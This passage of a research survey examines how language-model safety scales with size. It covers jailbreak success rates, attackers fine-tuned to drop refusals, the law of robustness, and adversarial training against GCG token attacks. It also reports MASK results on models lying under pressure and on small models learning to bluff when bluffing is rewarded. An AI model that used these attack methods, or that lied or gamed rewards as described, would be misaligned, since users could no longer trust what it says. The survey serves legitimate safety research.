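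A peak in attack success at middle sizes would make sense if models become able to follow an attack before they become able to recognize it. Wu and colleagues suggest that capacity may help with both, but they didn't test this, and they warn that their curves are not evidence of a particular capacity threshold. A badly trained 9B model alone could also produce a peak.

Even the first part of the pattern has exceptions. In the SmolLM family, the rate of harmful answers to direct requests rose from 48.6% at 135 million parameters to 71.4% at 1.7 billion. The smallest model probably couldn't write many answers that counted as harmful. Without enough safety training, greater ability made the larger model better at giving harmful advice.

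Yi and colleagues found that, across all their models, security tended to get worse as size decreased. They attribute this partly to helpfulness taking priority over safety in small models. But their weakest models include TinyLlama and MobileLlama, which differ from the Llama, Phi and Qwen models in developer and training as well as size. Within Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.2, the jailbreak averages rise with size.

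Whether a model appears safe can also depend on the choice of attack. Deniz and colleagues gave the 4B and 27B versions of Qwen3.5 over 98 out of 100 for jailbreak robustness, but when Wu and colleagues optimised attacks specifically for the 9B version, up to 71.6% succeeded. The two tests also used different prompts and judges, and *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) questions whether attack success rates can measure a system's safety except under particular conditions. Still, a model may well resist a standard collection of jailbreaks and fail against one designed for it, so the high scores are weaker evidence for a threshold below 4B than they first appear.

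### The gap between attacker and target

The studies discussed so far kept the attacker roughly the same and changed the target. In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) varied both. They tested more than 600 pairs, using 22 open models as attackers and 29 models as targets, including commercial models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic.

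Most assistants refuse to help attack another model, so the researchers first fine-tuned the attackers on about 1,500 harmful examples to remove their refusals. An attacker then tried to get the target to fulfil each of 50 harmful requests, using four methods that imitate human persuasion. It had up to 25 attempts per request with each method, and an attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. For each pair of attacker and target, the researchers kept the result of the most successful method.

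They measured ability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. Better attackers succeeded more often, almost in proportion to their scores. More capable targets were harder to break, especially once they were more capable than the strongest attacker. What mattered most was the difference between the two, which Panfilov and colleagues define as

$$\delta = \operatorname{logit}(a) - \operatorname{logit}(t), \qquad \operatorname{logit}(p) = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$$

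where $a$ is the attacker's score and $t$ the target's, both as fractions. The logit stretches out scores near 0 and 1, so going from 90% to 95% counts for more than going from 50% to 55%. The researchers then fitted a line for each target:

$$\operatorname{logit}(\text{ASR}) = k\delta + b$$

Here $k$ determines how quickly success rises with the attacker's advantage, and $b$ sets the success rate when attacker and target are equally capable. A lower $b$ means a better-defended target. For a typical target, $k$ was 1.73 and $b$ was −0.79.

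Suppose a small model scores 40% on the exam. The typical line then gives these success rates:

| Attacker's score | Gap $\delta$ | Predicted attack success |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | −0.44 | 17% |
| 40% | 0.00 | 31% |
| 60% | 0.81 | 65% |
| 80% | 1.79 | 91% |

The small model is the same in every row, but it looks fairly safe against the first attacker and almost defenceless against the last. No attacker in the study scored above about 62%, so the last row depends on the relationship holding for stronger attackers. Panfilov and colleagues make the same assumption when they model a skilled human attacker as scoring 89.8%, which would give a success rate of over 97% against this small model.

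This seems to conflict with the finding that more capable small models are more vulnerable to complicated attacks, but the studies cover different ranges of capability. The least capable model that Panfilov and colleagues tested was Llama-3.2-1B, which can follow most prompts, while many of Wang and colleagues' models were smaller or much less well trained. Extending the line to a 270M model would predict that attacks nearly always succeed, but some never do, so the line can describe only models that understand the attack.

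The exam score is also an imperfect measure of attacking ability. An attacker's success correlated more strongly with its scores in social sciences such as psychology than in technical subjects, perhaps because persuasion depends on understanding people. A weak model trained to jailbreak others might do much better than its score predicts.

### A minimum size that depends on the attacker

To keep attacks from succeeding more than 10% of the time, a model would, by the typical line, need to score about 60% if the attacker scores 40%, about 77% if the attacker scores 60%, and about 90% if the attacker scores 80%. As stronger attackers appear, an unchanged model could meet the target at release and miss it a year later. Panfilov and colleagues therefore recommend retesting existing systems whenever a much stronger open model comes out.

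The number of parameters affects the formula's result only through the exam score, which also depends on training. As Gemma 4 E2B shows, the size needed to reach a given score can fall quickly. But better training methods also improve attackers' models, and someone attacking a 2B model can use the largest model available. If ability were the only defence, a small model would always be at a disadvantage, and the minimum size would keep rising towards the size of the attacker's model.

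Jailbreak success also depends on how many attempts the attacker gets. *GPT-Red* (2026) found that a fixed attacker model succeeded more often as it made more calls to the target. In *Dynamic Jailbreaking Attack*, the typical prompt broke 31 of the 40 models within nine rounds, but the hardest prompts took as many as 926. A test that stopped after a few dozen rounds would have counted some of those prompts as resisted. Any claimed minimum size for jailbreak resistance therefore has to specify how capable the attacker is and how long it can keep trying.

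Robustness doesn't depend only on a model's ability. The 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 and the 8B version of Llama 3 were much more robust than expected from their exam scores, even against far more capable attackers. Panfilov and colleagues attribute this to heavy safety training, which in Llama 3 8B apparently included adversarial training. Llama 2 is also known for refusing harmless requests, so some of its robustness came from being less useful. Later Llama models, including larger and more capable ones, were only about as robust as expected from their ability.

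## Whether robustness requires more parameters

Under certain conditions, a model needs far more parameters to fit its training data if small changes to the input must also have only small effects on the output. This mathematical result suggests that some models may be too small for any amount of safety training to make them robust, even if heavy safety training can make a model more robust than its general ability would predict. Researchers have also tested the question directly by training models of very different sizes against the same attacks.

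### The law of robustness

A model with about $n$ parameters can usually fit $n$ training examples, for the same reason that $n$ unknowns are enough to solve $n$ equations. Bubeck and Sellke (2021) proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* that fitting the examples smoothly takes about $nd$ parameters, where $d$ is the dimension of the data (784 for an image with 784 pixels, for instance).

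Smoothness here means a small Lipschitz constant. For a model $f$, this is the smallest number $L$ for which

$$|f(x) - f(x')| \le L\,\|x - x'\|$$

holds for every pair of inputs $x$ and $x'$. If $L$ is 3, moving the input by 0.1 changes the output by at most 0.3. If $L$ is very large, an attacker may be able to reverse the output with a change too small for a person to notice.

Leaving out constants and logarithms, the law is

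$$L \gtrsim \sqrt{\frac{nd}{p}}$$

where $p$ is the number of parameters. Suppose there are 100,000 examples with 10,000 dimensions each, and the model has 100 million parameters. Then $nd$ is a billion, $nd/p$ is 10, and $L$ must be at least about 3.2. The same data give these bounds for other sizes:

| Parameters | Lower bound on $L$, up to constants |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 |
| 10 million | 10 |
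| 100 million | 3.2 |
| 1 billion | 1 |

Since the constants are missing, the ratios mean more than the values. Halving the bound takes four times as many parameters.

The proof starts with a single smooth function and random labels of +1 and −1. In high dimensions, a smooth function gives nearly the same output for most inputs, so it is unlikely to be close to +1 on half of the examples and −1 on the other half. The chance that it fits all $n$ labels is at most about $e^{-nd/L^2}$. A model with $p$ parameters can represent roughly $e^p$ meaningfully different functions, so the chance that any of them fits is at most about

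$$e^{\,p - nd/L^2}$$

This is tiny unless $p$ is at least about $nd/L^2$, which rearranges to the law.

Bubeck and Sellke also showed that about $nd$ parameters can be enough. Their construction stores the position and label of every example and puts a smooth bump of the right height at each position. That takes $n(d+1)$ parameters, or about a billion in the example above. But that many parameters don't guarantee a smooth fit. In *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness*, Peter (2026) cites work in which one type of network stayed non-robust however large it was.

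If the law applies to a small assistant, distilling from a larger model can't help much either. Bubeck and Sellke proved that learning from a larger network improves the small network's trade-off by at most a factor that depends on the logarithm of the larger network's size.

### What the law assumes

The law applies only when the labels are partly random and the model has memorised some of that noise, so that it fits the labels more closely than it could by learning the real pattern alone. Without noise, a simple smooth function might fit all the data. Bubeck and Sellke point out that a developer could perhaps avoid the law by stopping training before the model memorises noise.

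The inputs must also satisfy isoperimetry, which makes a smooth function's outputs cluster around their average. Points spread evenly over a high-dimensional sphere satisfy it. Peter shows that somewhat weaker conditions are enough, and extends the law to models with several outputs and to data where each example depends on the previous one.

The last assumption is that the parameters aren't astronomically large. Bubeck and Sellke constructed three-layer networks that violate the law by using huge weights. The assumption is mostly unnecessary for two-layer networks. Shmalo (2026) proved in *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* that a common class of them satisfies the law up to one logarithmic factor, whatever the size of their weights.

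The isoperimetry assumption matters most to whether there is a minimum size. In *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang (2023) dropped it and could prove only that $L$ is at least of order $\sqrt{n/p}$. For the model with 100 million parameters, that lowers the bound from 3.2 to 0.03, which is hardly a restriction. About $n$ parameters might then be enough for a smooth fit. As evidence, Wu, Huang and Zhang note that models with 10 to 100 million parameters can robustly fit ImageNet, a collection of over 10 million photographs.

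They also proved a bound of order $n^{1/d}$ that doesn't depend on the number of parameters. With 100,000 examples, it is about 1 if the data have 10,000 dimensions and 3.2 if they have 10. When there are many examples in few dimensions, some lie so close together that fitting their noisy labels requires the model's output to change sharply, however large the model is.

### Why the law gives no minimum size for language models

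Calculating a minimum size from the law requires knowing $d$, and the number of values in each input is only an upper limit on it. Each image in MNIST, a standard set of 60,000 handwritten digits, has 784 pixels, but most arrangements of 784 pixels look nothing like a digit. Bubeck and Sellke cite estimates that put the effective dimension of MNIST at slightly more than 10.

Bubeck and Sellke guessed that ImageNet's effective dimension was a couple of orders of magnitude below the roughly 200,000 values in each image. This led them to suggest that a robust model might need 10 to 100 billion parameters. They also cite an estimate of about 40 dimensions, which would reduce the requirement to around 560 million parameters. They call these estimates highly speculative, and it seems hard to do better for language, where even the choice of distance between inputs is unclear.

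Text is made of separate tokens, and a small change in wording can completely change the right answer. For example, a model should help someone blow up a balloon but not a house. A jailbreak, however, can replace nearly every word of a request without changing its meaning. So a model whose answers changed slowly with the wording wouldn't necessarily be well aligned. Smoothness with respect to the meaning of requests would be more useful, but nobody has a reliable way to measure it.

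Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also fit the theory poorly because their attention step has no finite Lipschitz constant in general. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) notes this problem and proves a law for classifiers that uses the average distance from an input to the nearest input the model would classify differently. Keeping that distance large while fitting the training data again takes about $nd$ parameters. This law covers models whose outputs jump, but it still requires isoperimetry and a value for $d$.

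It is also unclear what counts as an example. If every token of pretraining text counts, a 1B model trained on 10 trillion tokens has 10,000 examples per parameter. It can't memorise the noise in that much text, so the law doesn't apply. Safety training is closer to the setting the law describes. With 10,000 safety examples, a 1B model has 100,000 parameters per example, and the law restricts it only if the effective dimension is above about 100,000. Such a model takes in a 100-token prompt as about 200,000 numbers, but real prompts presumably vary in far fewer independent ways. Whether the law constrains a 1B model depends on how many.

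Finally, the law concerns how smoothly a model fits its training data, while users need it to behave well on new prompts under attack. Bubeck and Sellke left open how the two are connected. *Does Order Matter* (More, Das and colleagues, 2026) makes some progress on this question, but its bounds don't involve the number of parameters.

### Small image classifiers that learned nothing

The experimental case for a minimum size began with image classifiers. Madry and colleagues, in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (2017), trained networks of several sizes on images that a strong attack had altered to fool them. The smallest networks failed to learn anything meaningful. Somewhat larger ones gained robustness only by getting worse at classifying ordinary images, and the results improved as the networks grew. Bubeck and Sellke read the MNIST results as showing that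 accuracy under attack jumped from about 10%, the same as guessing, to about 90% at around 200,000 parameters.

Later work suggests that this apparently sharp minimum size arose because training failed to find a robust solution that the small networks could represent. *On the Loss Landscape of Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that many small networks have good robust solutions that training against a constant attack strength misses. Training a large network and then removing most of its connections can produce such a small network, and starting with weaker attacks also helps. In *Robust Sensible Adversarial Learning of Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (2022), the smallest network collapsed under ordinary adversarial training at all three learning rates tried, but not under a modified method.

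### Language models of 7.6 million to 12 billion parameters

Howe and colleagues ran the largest experiment of this kind on language models, using Pythia models from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters and Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion to 14 billion. They replaced the part of each model that produces text with one that assigns one of two labels, then trained each model on 20,000 examples of a task. The tasks included detecting spam, telling positive film reviews from negative ones, checking whether two passwords match, and identifying the longer of two words.

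They chose classification because even the smallest model could do most of these tasks, with 98% accuracy on spam, for example. If a model fails a task even when it isn't attacked, its failures under attack reveal little about robustness, so attack success is measured as the share of originally correct answers that the attack made wrong.

The main attack, GCG, uses the model's gradients to search for ten tokens to append to the text. A second attack, BEAST, builds a string of 25 tokens by testing many candidates without using gradients, and a third tries random tokens.

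Before any training against attacks, larger models were not reliably more robust. On film reviews, the GCG attack succeeded almost every time against the 7.6M Pythia model and less than 20% of the time against the 12B model. On spam, the 6.7B Pythia model was easier to fool than the 124M model, and on word length, size made no visible difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on film reviews but not on spam.

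*Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, an earlier report on the same project, attributes much of this variation to chance. Models of the same size could differ greatly in robustness when they were fine-tuned from slightly different points near the end of pretraining. These differences were sometimes larger than the effect of a tenfold increase in size.

### Training against the attack

Adversarial training was much more consistent. In each round, Howe and colleagues attacked the current model on 200 examples and added the altered examples to a pool. They then trained the model on 1,000 examples, some from the pool and some unaltered. On several tasks, attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds. With enough rounds, it fell below 5% at every model size, and accuracy on unaltered text usually held steady or improved.

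The earlier report seemed to find a limit on how robust small models could become. After 30 rounds each, models between 7 million and 1 billion parameters levelled off, with the smaller ones less robust. The report noted that the small models might just need more rounds, since each round takes much less compute for them. In the later experiments, the smallest model got 60 rounds and the largest got 5, so that all sizes used similar compute, and the apparent limit disappeared.

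Larger models needed fewer rounds, and so fewer attacked examples, to reach a given level of robustness, but they used more compute in total. Needing fewer examples matters if a developer pays people to invent jailbreaks. A developer who can generate attacks automatically can make up for a model's small size by running more rounds.

Size helped more when the attack changed. After training against adversarial tokens at the end of the text, the larger Pythia models kept most of their robustness when the tokens appeared 90% of the way through. Smaller models improved more slowly or stopped improving. On a harder task, judging which of two conversations is more harmless, none of the 0.5B Qwen2.5 model's robustness carried over to the new position. No model reliably resisted tokens placed at the beginning.

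These results are better evidence for a minimum size than the results on the original attack, because a deployed model will face attacks that its developer didn't anticipate. But they don't show where the minimum is, and even the 12B model failed when the attack was moved far enough. A developer could also train the model on attacks in other positions.

Howe and colleagues then measured how much compute an attacker needs to reach a 2% success rate against models with different amounts of adversarial training. At every model size, doubling the defender's compute less than doubled the compute the attacker needed. If both sides keep doubling their compute, attacks on a model of fixed size will therefore succeed more often.

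For the same defence compute, larger models took more compute to attack, so defence might eventually take less compute than attack if models keep growing. That extrapolation goes beyond the sizes tested. It also doesn't help the developer of a 1B model, who can't make the model larger and can only keep retraining it.

### The cost of reaching a fixed target

Canale reanalyzed the data that Howe and colleagues published for eight Pythia classifiers, from 7.6 million to 2.6 billion parameters, to examine how much more training a larger model needs. To meet the target, a model had to hold the success rate of a strong version of the GCG attack to at most 10% in two consecutive tests and lose no more than 2 points of accuracy on unaltered text.

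On spam detection, there were two runs at each size, and all 16 reached the target. In terms of the burden law, the exponent was 0.60, so a model ten times larger needed about four times as much compute. As a share of pretraining compute, the cost fell from about 0.3% for the smallest model to 0.03% for the largest. The other tasks had lower exponents:

| Task | Sizes included | Exponent | 95% interval |
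|---|---|---|---|
| Spam | 8 | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 |
| Film reviews | 7 | 0.35 | 0.15 to 0.54 |
| Matching passwords | 8 | 0.40 | 0.24 to 0.55 |
| Word length | 7 | 0.49 | 0.19 to 0.78 |

The smallest model, with 7.6 million parameters, is missing from two of the tasks because its accuracy was below 90% before any attack. With the training it got, it was too small for basic competence on those tasks, so they couldn't provide a useful test of its robustness.

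The exponents may be too low because the smaller models probably used more training compute than they needed. They went through more rounds, against attacks that strengthened more slowly. Among the four smallest models, which all had the same schedule, the exponent on spam was 0.25, but its interval runs from −0.37 to 0.87. The compute needed at each size is therefore uncertain, but the finding that a 7.6M model can reach the target still holds.

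Changing the attack used in training mattered far more than changing the model's size. None of the models trained against random tokens, a weaker attack, reached the target against GCG on any of the four tasks, and their lowest attack success rates were between 15% and 35%. The 7.6M spam classifier trained against GCG met the target, while a 2.6B one trained against random tokens missed it. Someone who had tested only random-token training would have concluded that the minimum size was above 2.6B.

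The law of robustness is compatible with the smallest model's success. With 20,000 training examples, that model has about 380 parameters per example, so the law restricts it only if emails have an effective dimension above 380. The model also only had to withstand ten strange tokens at the end of an email, which doesn't require it to be smooth everywhere. *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* suggests that a model might learn to ignore the last few tokens when they look suspicious, and a rule that simple shouldn't take many parameters.

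### From classifiers to assistants

Such a rule would do little for an assistant. Attackers can use role-play or persuasion, and the assistant can't ignore the suspicious part of a prompt, because that part may contain what the user wants. Added text may also change the right answer. An email is still spam after someone adds ten tokens, but a question about poisons can become reasonable when the user adds that a child has swallowed something.

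Success and failure are also harder to define for a model that writes freely. In *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026) point out that one can check directly whether a scoring model has given a bad text a higher score than a good one. A model that writes freely has an effectively unlimited range of bad outputs, so adversarial training may stop it from producing the answer an attack aimed for but leave thousands of equally harmful answers available.

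Even among scoring models, Tamber and colleagues found that training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others. Training against several kinds together gave broader protection and made the models better at their ordinary tasks. A small assistant might need a similar mixture covering many more kinds of attack, and the spam results don't show whether 7.6 million or even a billion parameters would be enough to learn it.

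Howe and colleagues also attacked one set of assistants, the Qwen2.5-Instruct models, with GCG. Robustness improved steadily with size, up to 14B parameters. They think this is because the models had gone through safety training, and larger models need fewer examples to learn from it. If so, more safety training might close the gap for the smaller models, as more rounds of adversarial training did for the classifiers. They didn't test this, since they adversarially trained only the classifiers.

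The classifier results apply more directly to guard models, which also choose between labels. But recognising harm is harder than recognising spam. When choosing the more harmless of two conversations, the 7.6M Pythia model was right 59% of the time and the largest Qwen2.5 model 71%, compared with 50% for guessing. Attack success on this task counts only answers that were correct before the attack, so a classifier could resist nearly every attack and still be bad at recognising harm.

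## Honesty in small and large models

An assistant that resists every jailbreak can still mislead its users. People use the word "honesty" for four abilities, which change differently with model size. Truthfulness is saying what is true, and honesty in the strict sense is saying what one believes. Calibration means that when a model reports 70% confidence, it is right about 70% of the time. Abstention is admitting that one doesn't know.

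### Truthfulness

Lin, Hilton and Evans introduced TruthfulQA in 2021 and found that larger pretrained models were less truthful because they repeated common misconceptions more often. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) notes that still larger models have since reversed the trend. Even in 2021, the trend depended on the prompt. Canale cites a result from that year by Askell and colleagues, in which larger models did better on TruthfulQA if the prompt presented them as a helpful, honest assistant.

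Later evidence mostly shows truthfulness improving with size. Ren and colleagues asked Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models factual questions in a neutral way, and accuracy rose from 20.8% at 0.5B parameters to 66.0% at 72B. Canale's exponent for truthfulness, −0.05, also indicates improvement with size.

Making a model larger doesn't eliminate false answers, though. Some facts, such as most people's birthdays, follow no pattern, so a model can know them only if it has read them. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues proved in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that, for such facts, a well-calibrated pretrained model's error rate is at least roughly the share that appear only once in its training text. If 20% of the birthdays appear only once, the model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong, however many parameters it has.

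### Contradicting a belief under pressure

Each of the MASK benchmark's 1,500 examples concerns a claim with a known answer, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The test has three steps:

1. The model receives a pressure prompt, which gives it a reason to state a falsehood. It may, for instance, have to continue a draft that already contains one.
2. The model receives a neutral question about the same claim three times, plus two related questions if the claim is a yes-or-no matter. If the answers agree, they count as its belief.
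3. A second model works out what each response implies about the claim, and a program compares the statement with the belief. A contradiction counts as a lie.

The honesty score is the share of examples without a lie. Evasive answers and cases without a consistent belief don't count as lies. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic result 86.4% of the time.

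In a comparison of 27 models from five families, accuracy rose with training compute (a rank correlation of +87.3%), while the honesty score fell (−59.9%). If size caused the fall in honesty, smaller models would be more honest.

One objection is that a model must hold a stable belief before it can lie about it, and small models often lack one. The full results in the table show how much this matters. "Neither" covers evasion and missing beliefs. The last column leaves out those cases and gives the share of the remaining answers that were lies.

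| Model | Honest | Lies | Neither | Share of lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 15.9% | 15.4% | 68.7% | 49% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 25.7% | 26.9% | 47.4% | 51% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 30.7% | 33.8% | 35.5% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28.9% | 39.0% | 32.1% | 57% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 26.5% | 47.7% | 25.8% | 64% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 28.7% | 43.9% | 27.4% | 60% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 23.2% | 49.2% | 27.6% | 68% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 49% |
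| Llama 3.1 8B | 18.8% | 23.5% | 57.7% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 27.1% | 43.5% | 29.4% | 62% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 21.6% | 28.0% | 50.4% | 56% |

The 0.5B model lies less than a third as often as the 72B model, but it also gives fewer honest answers. When it takes a position, it contradicts itself about half the time, roughly the rate expected on yes-or-no claims if its statements were unrelated to its beliefs. Its low rate of lying comes mostly from incapacity, as does the jailbreak resistance of very small models.

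That doesn't account for the whole trend, since the share of lies still rises from 52% at 3B to 68% at 72B. When Ren and colleagues excluded cases where a model had no consistent belief, the correlation with compute weakened but stayed negative. The correlation disappeared when they ran each pressure prompt ten times and counted a model as lying if it lied even once. By that stricter measure, the 0.5B model lied on 41.1% of examples and the 72B on 61.9%, a much smaller gap. Perhaps larger models are better at playing the role a pressure prompt gives them, which often requires lying.

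The other objection is that the 27 models differed in training as well as compute. Llama 2 70B lied about as often as the 1.5B Qwen2.5 (26.7% and 26.9%), and Llama 3.1 405B lied much less than the 70B version. Among commercial models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied on 26.6% of examples and Grok 2 on 63.0%. Ren and colleagues attribute high scores to design decisions and fine-tuning, and later results are consistent with this. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) reports that honesty on MASK can differ greatly between models of similar size and accuracy. *Lies We Can See* (2026), which reran the test on 12 models that can read images, found high scores for both GPT-5 and the smaller GPT-5-mini.

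Researchers can also change a model's honesty without changing its size. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, added a vector associated with honest answers to the activations of several layers at once. Llama-3.1-8B's MASK score rose from 20.8 to 38.0, and Qwen2.5-14B's from 23.4 to 30.1. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) raised Llama-3.3-70B's score from 53.6% to 81.2% with a similar technique, but it seems to score evasive answers more generously, so the two papers' scores aren't comparable. Even a prompt can help, as in the *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), where asking Meta's Code World Model for structured reasoning reduced the number of lies from 237 to 173 across 387 MASK examples.

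A different test shows the same pattern for small models. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) reports a lying rate of 8.5% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 30.0% for the 7B model. Deleting a small set of weights lowered the 7B model's rate by 24 percentage points, to below the 1.5B model's original rate.

### When bluffing pays

*Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that training can make a small model dishonest. In one task, a model must say whether a Python function is correct. If it says the function is buggy, it must give an input on which the function fails, and a program checks that input. If it says the function is correct, it gets a fixed reward with no check, so bluffing that a buggy function is correct is always rewarded.

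Let $b$ be the reward for the bluff, $r$ the reward for a valid counterexample, and $p$ the chance that the model's counterexample works. The honest attempt earns more on average when

$$\frac{pr}{b} > 1$$

One of the coding models began with a $p$ of 0.735. If a valid counterexample earns 1 point, the model should stay honest as long as the bluff earns less than about 0.73. Bottman and Oblomkov tested this rule in seven settings, covering code, logic and school maths, with models of 1.5B to about 4B parameters. No run with a ratio above 1 ended with the model giving up the attempts. In runs with a ratio below 1, the model gave them up unless its attempts improved quickly enough during training to raise the ratio above 1.

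On one of the logic tasks, a 3B model learned to bluff in almost every case, but a probe fitted beforehand could still read the right answer from its activations. So the model's dishonesty was not due to a lack of information.

Ability matters here indirectly, through $p$. A weaker model has a lower $p$, so a reward that keeps a strong model honest may teach a weak one to bluff. However, a developer can raise $p$ without adding parameters. A 3B model's success rate on the harder logic task rose from 0.66 to 0.77 after it practised with a reward given only for answers with valid proofs. The practised model stayed honest in all three runs at a payoff where the original model had stayed honest in none of its three.

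### Knowing how sure one is

*Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath et al., 2022) found that calibration improved with model size. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim et al., 2025) summarises the work as showing that, with the right prompt, a model could estimate the probability that an answer was correct, and that larger models' estimates were closer to how often the answers were correct.

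Kalai and colleagues argue that one basic form of calibration needs very little capacity. Take the set $A$ of responses that a model considers likelier than some threshold, and compare the total probability the model gives them, $\hat p(A)$, with the share of real text they make up, $p(A)$:

$$\delta = \left|\hat p(A) - p(A)\right|$$

If the two differ, the model could predict text better by scaling all those probabilities up or down together. Pretraining optimizes prediction, so it pushes $\delta$ towards zero in any model that can make this adjustment. A model that gave every response the same probability would have a $\delta$ of zero without having learned anything.

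That last case also shows how little this form of calibration guarantees. It requires a model's average confidence to roughly match its accuracy, but the model needn't be more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones. In one set of results from *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026), two reward schemes cut a model's calibration error from 0.51 to about 0.05 or less, while its accuracy fell from 9% to zero. The error was low because the model had almost no confidence in its answers, all of which were wrong. Another scheme cut the error only to 0.15 but doubled the accuracy.

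Even a large model can lose calibration during post-training. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's measurements of GPT-4, which was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pretraining and less so after reinforcement learning.

### Questions with no answer

A calibrated model may still answer every question. AbstentionBench tests whether models decline to answer when they should, using more than 35,000 questions that nobody could answer properly. One asks how much of a drug to give a dog, and includes the dose per kilogram but not the dog's weight. Others rest on false premises or concern things nobody knows.

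Going from 8B to 405B parameters in the Llama 3 family made almost no difference to how often the models declined such questions. But two models given reasoning training declined 24% less often on average than the models they came from, even on maths and science. Kirichenko and colleagues also followed one model through the stages of its post-training. Imitating example answers and learning from preferences mostly helped, but reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers then undid some of the gain.

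The reasoning models often expressed doubt while working on a question but then gave a definite answer. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) likewise reports that such models register internally that a problem can't be solved but fail to say so. This resembles the finding that models can recognise a harmful request and still comply.

AbstentionBench tested no models with fewer than 7B parameters, so it leaves open whether much smaller ones do worse. It does show that scale alone doesn't make models abstain reliably. Warning models about penalties for wrong answers isn't enough either. Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025), in *Honesty over Accuracy*, told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose them up to 100 points and that they could decline without penalty. The models typically declined less than 1% of the time and still got more than 10% wrong.

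### Whether a small model can know its limits

The usual explanation for models' reluctance to admit they don't know is that developers reward guessing. Most tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that guesses a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of a point, so on average it scores higher than if it had declined to answer. Kalai and colleagues propose deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer, so that answering raises a model's expected score only if its chance of being right is above $t$. With a penalty of 9 points, for example, a model should answer only when it is more than 90% sure.

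OpenAI's article *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) argues that a model doesn't have to be large to avoid false answers, and that it may be easier for a small model to recognise its limits. For example, a model that has learned no Māori can simply say that it doesn't know when asked a question in Māori, while a model that has learned some has to judge whether it has understood each question well enough to answer.

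The argument holds for subjects that a model has never seen in training. But a small model trained on trillions of words has usually seen a little of everything, so on most subjects it is like the model that knows some Māori. A small model also has to recognize that the language is Māori. The example shows that a model can be ignorant without saying false things, but it doesn't show that honesty will be easy for small models.

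OpenAI's figures fit the view that rewards matter more than size. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, o4-mini declined to answer 1% of the time, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. The newer gpt-5-thinking-mini declined 52% of the time, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. OpenAI doesn't publish the models' sizes, but the newer one made about two thirds fewer errors even though it answered slightly fewer questions correctly.

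### Training small models to say "I don't know"

Mohamadi and colleagues tried the penalty on a small model, Qwen3-1.7B, using logic puzzles in which some characters always lie and others always tell the truth. A right answer earned 1 point, "I don't know" earned nothing, and a wrong answer cost $\lambda$ points. Answering therefore pays when the model's chance of being right is above

$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda}$$

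which is 50% for a penalty of 1 and about 95% for a penalty of 20.

Without a penalty, the model got about 15% of the puzzles wrong and almost never declined. With a penalty of 1, errors fell below 2%. The model declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easy ones, so it had partly learned to tell them apart. Many of its refusals were unnecessary, though. When the researchers repeated a puzzle each time the model declined it, the share it solved rose from 77.5% to 92.5%. With a penalty of 20, it declined every puzzle.

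Two experiments show how many right answers a model can lose this way. One applied the same method to competition maths problems. The other, in *Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), used medical exam questions, gave 1 point for a right answer, deducted 1 for a wrong one, and varied the reward for "I don't know".

| Model and test | Training | Right | Wrong | "I don't know" |
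|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, maths | No penalty | 89% | 11% | About 0% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, maths | Penalty of 1 | 88% | 6% | About 6% |
| Qwen3.5-4B, maths | Penalty of 10 | 63% | 3% | 34% |
| Granite 2B, medicine | Before training | 45% | 49% | 7% |
| Granite 2B, medicine | "I don't know" earns 0 | 15% | 6% | 78% |
| Granite 2B, medicine | "I don't know" earns 0.3 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Qwen3-4B, medicine | Before training | 65% | 27% | 7% |
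| Qwen3-4B, medicine | "I don't know" earns 0 | 56% | 27% | 16% |
| Qwen3-4B, medicine | "I don't know" earns 0.3 | 48% | 10% | 41% |

On the maths problems, a penalty of 1 removed nearly half the errors and lowered accuracy by about one point. A penalty of 10 removed most of the rest, but accuracy fell by 26 points, so roughly three quarters of the abstentions replaced answers that would have been right.

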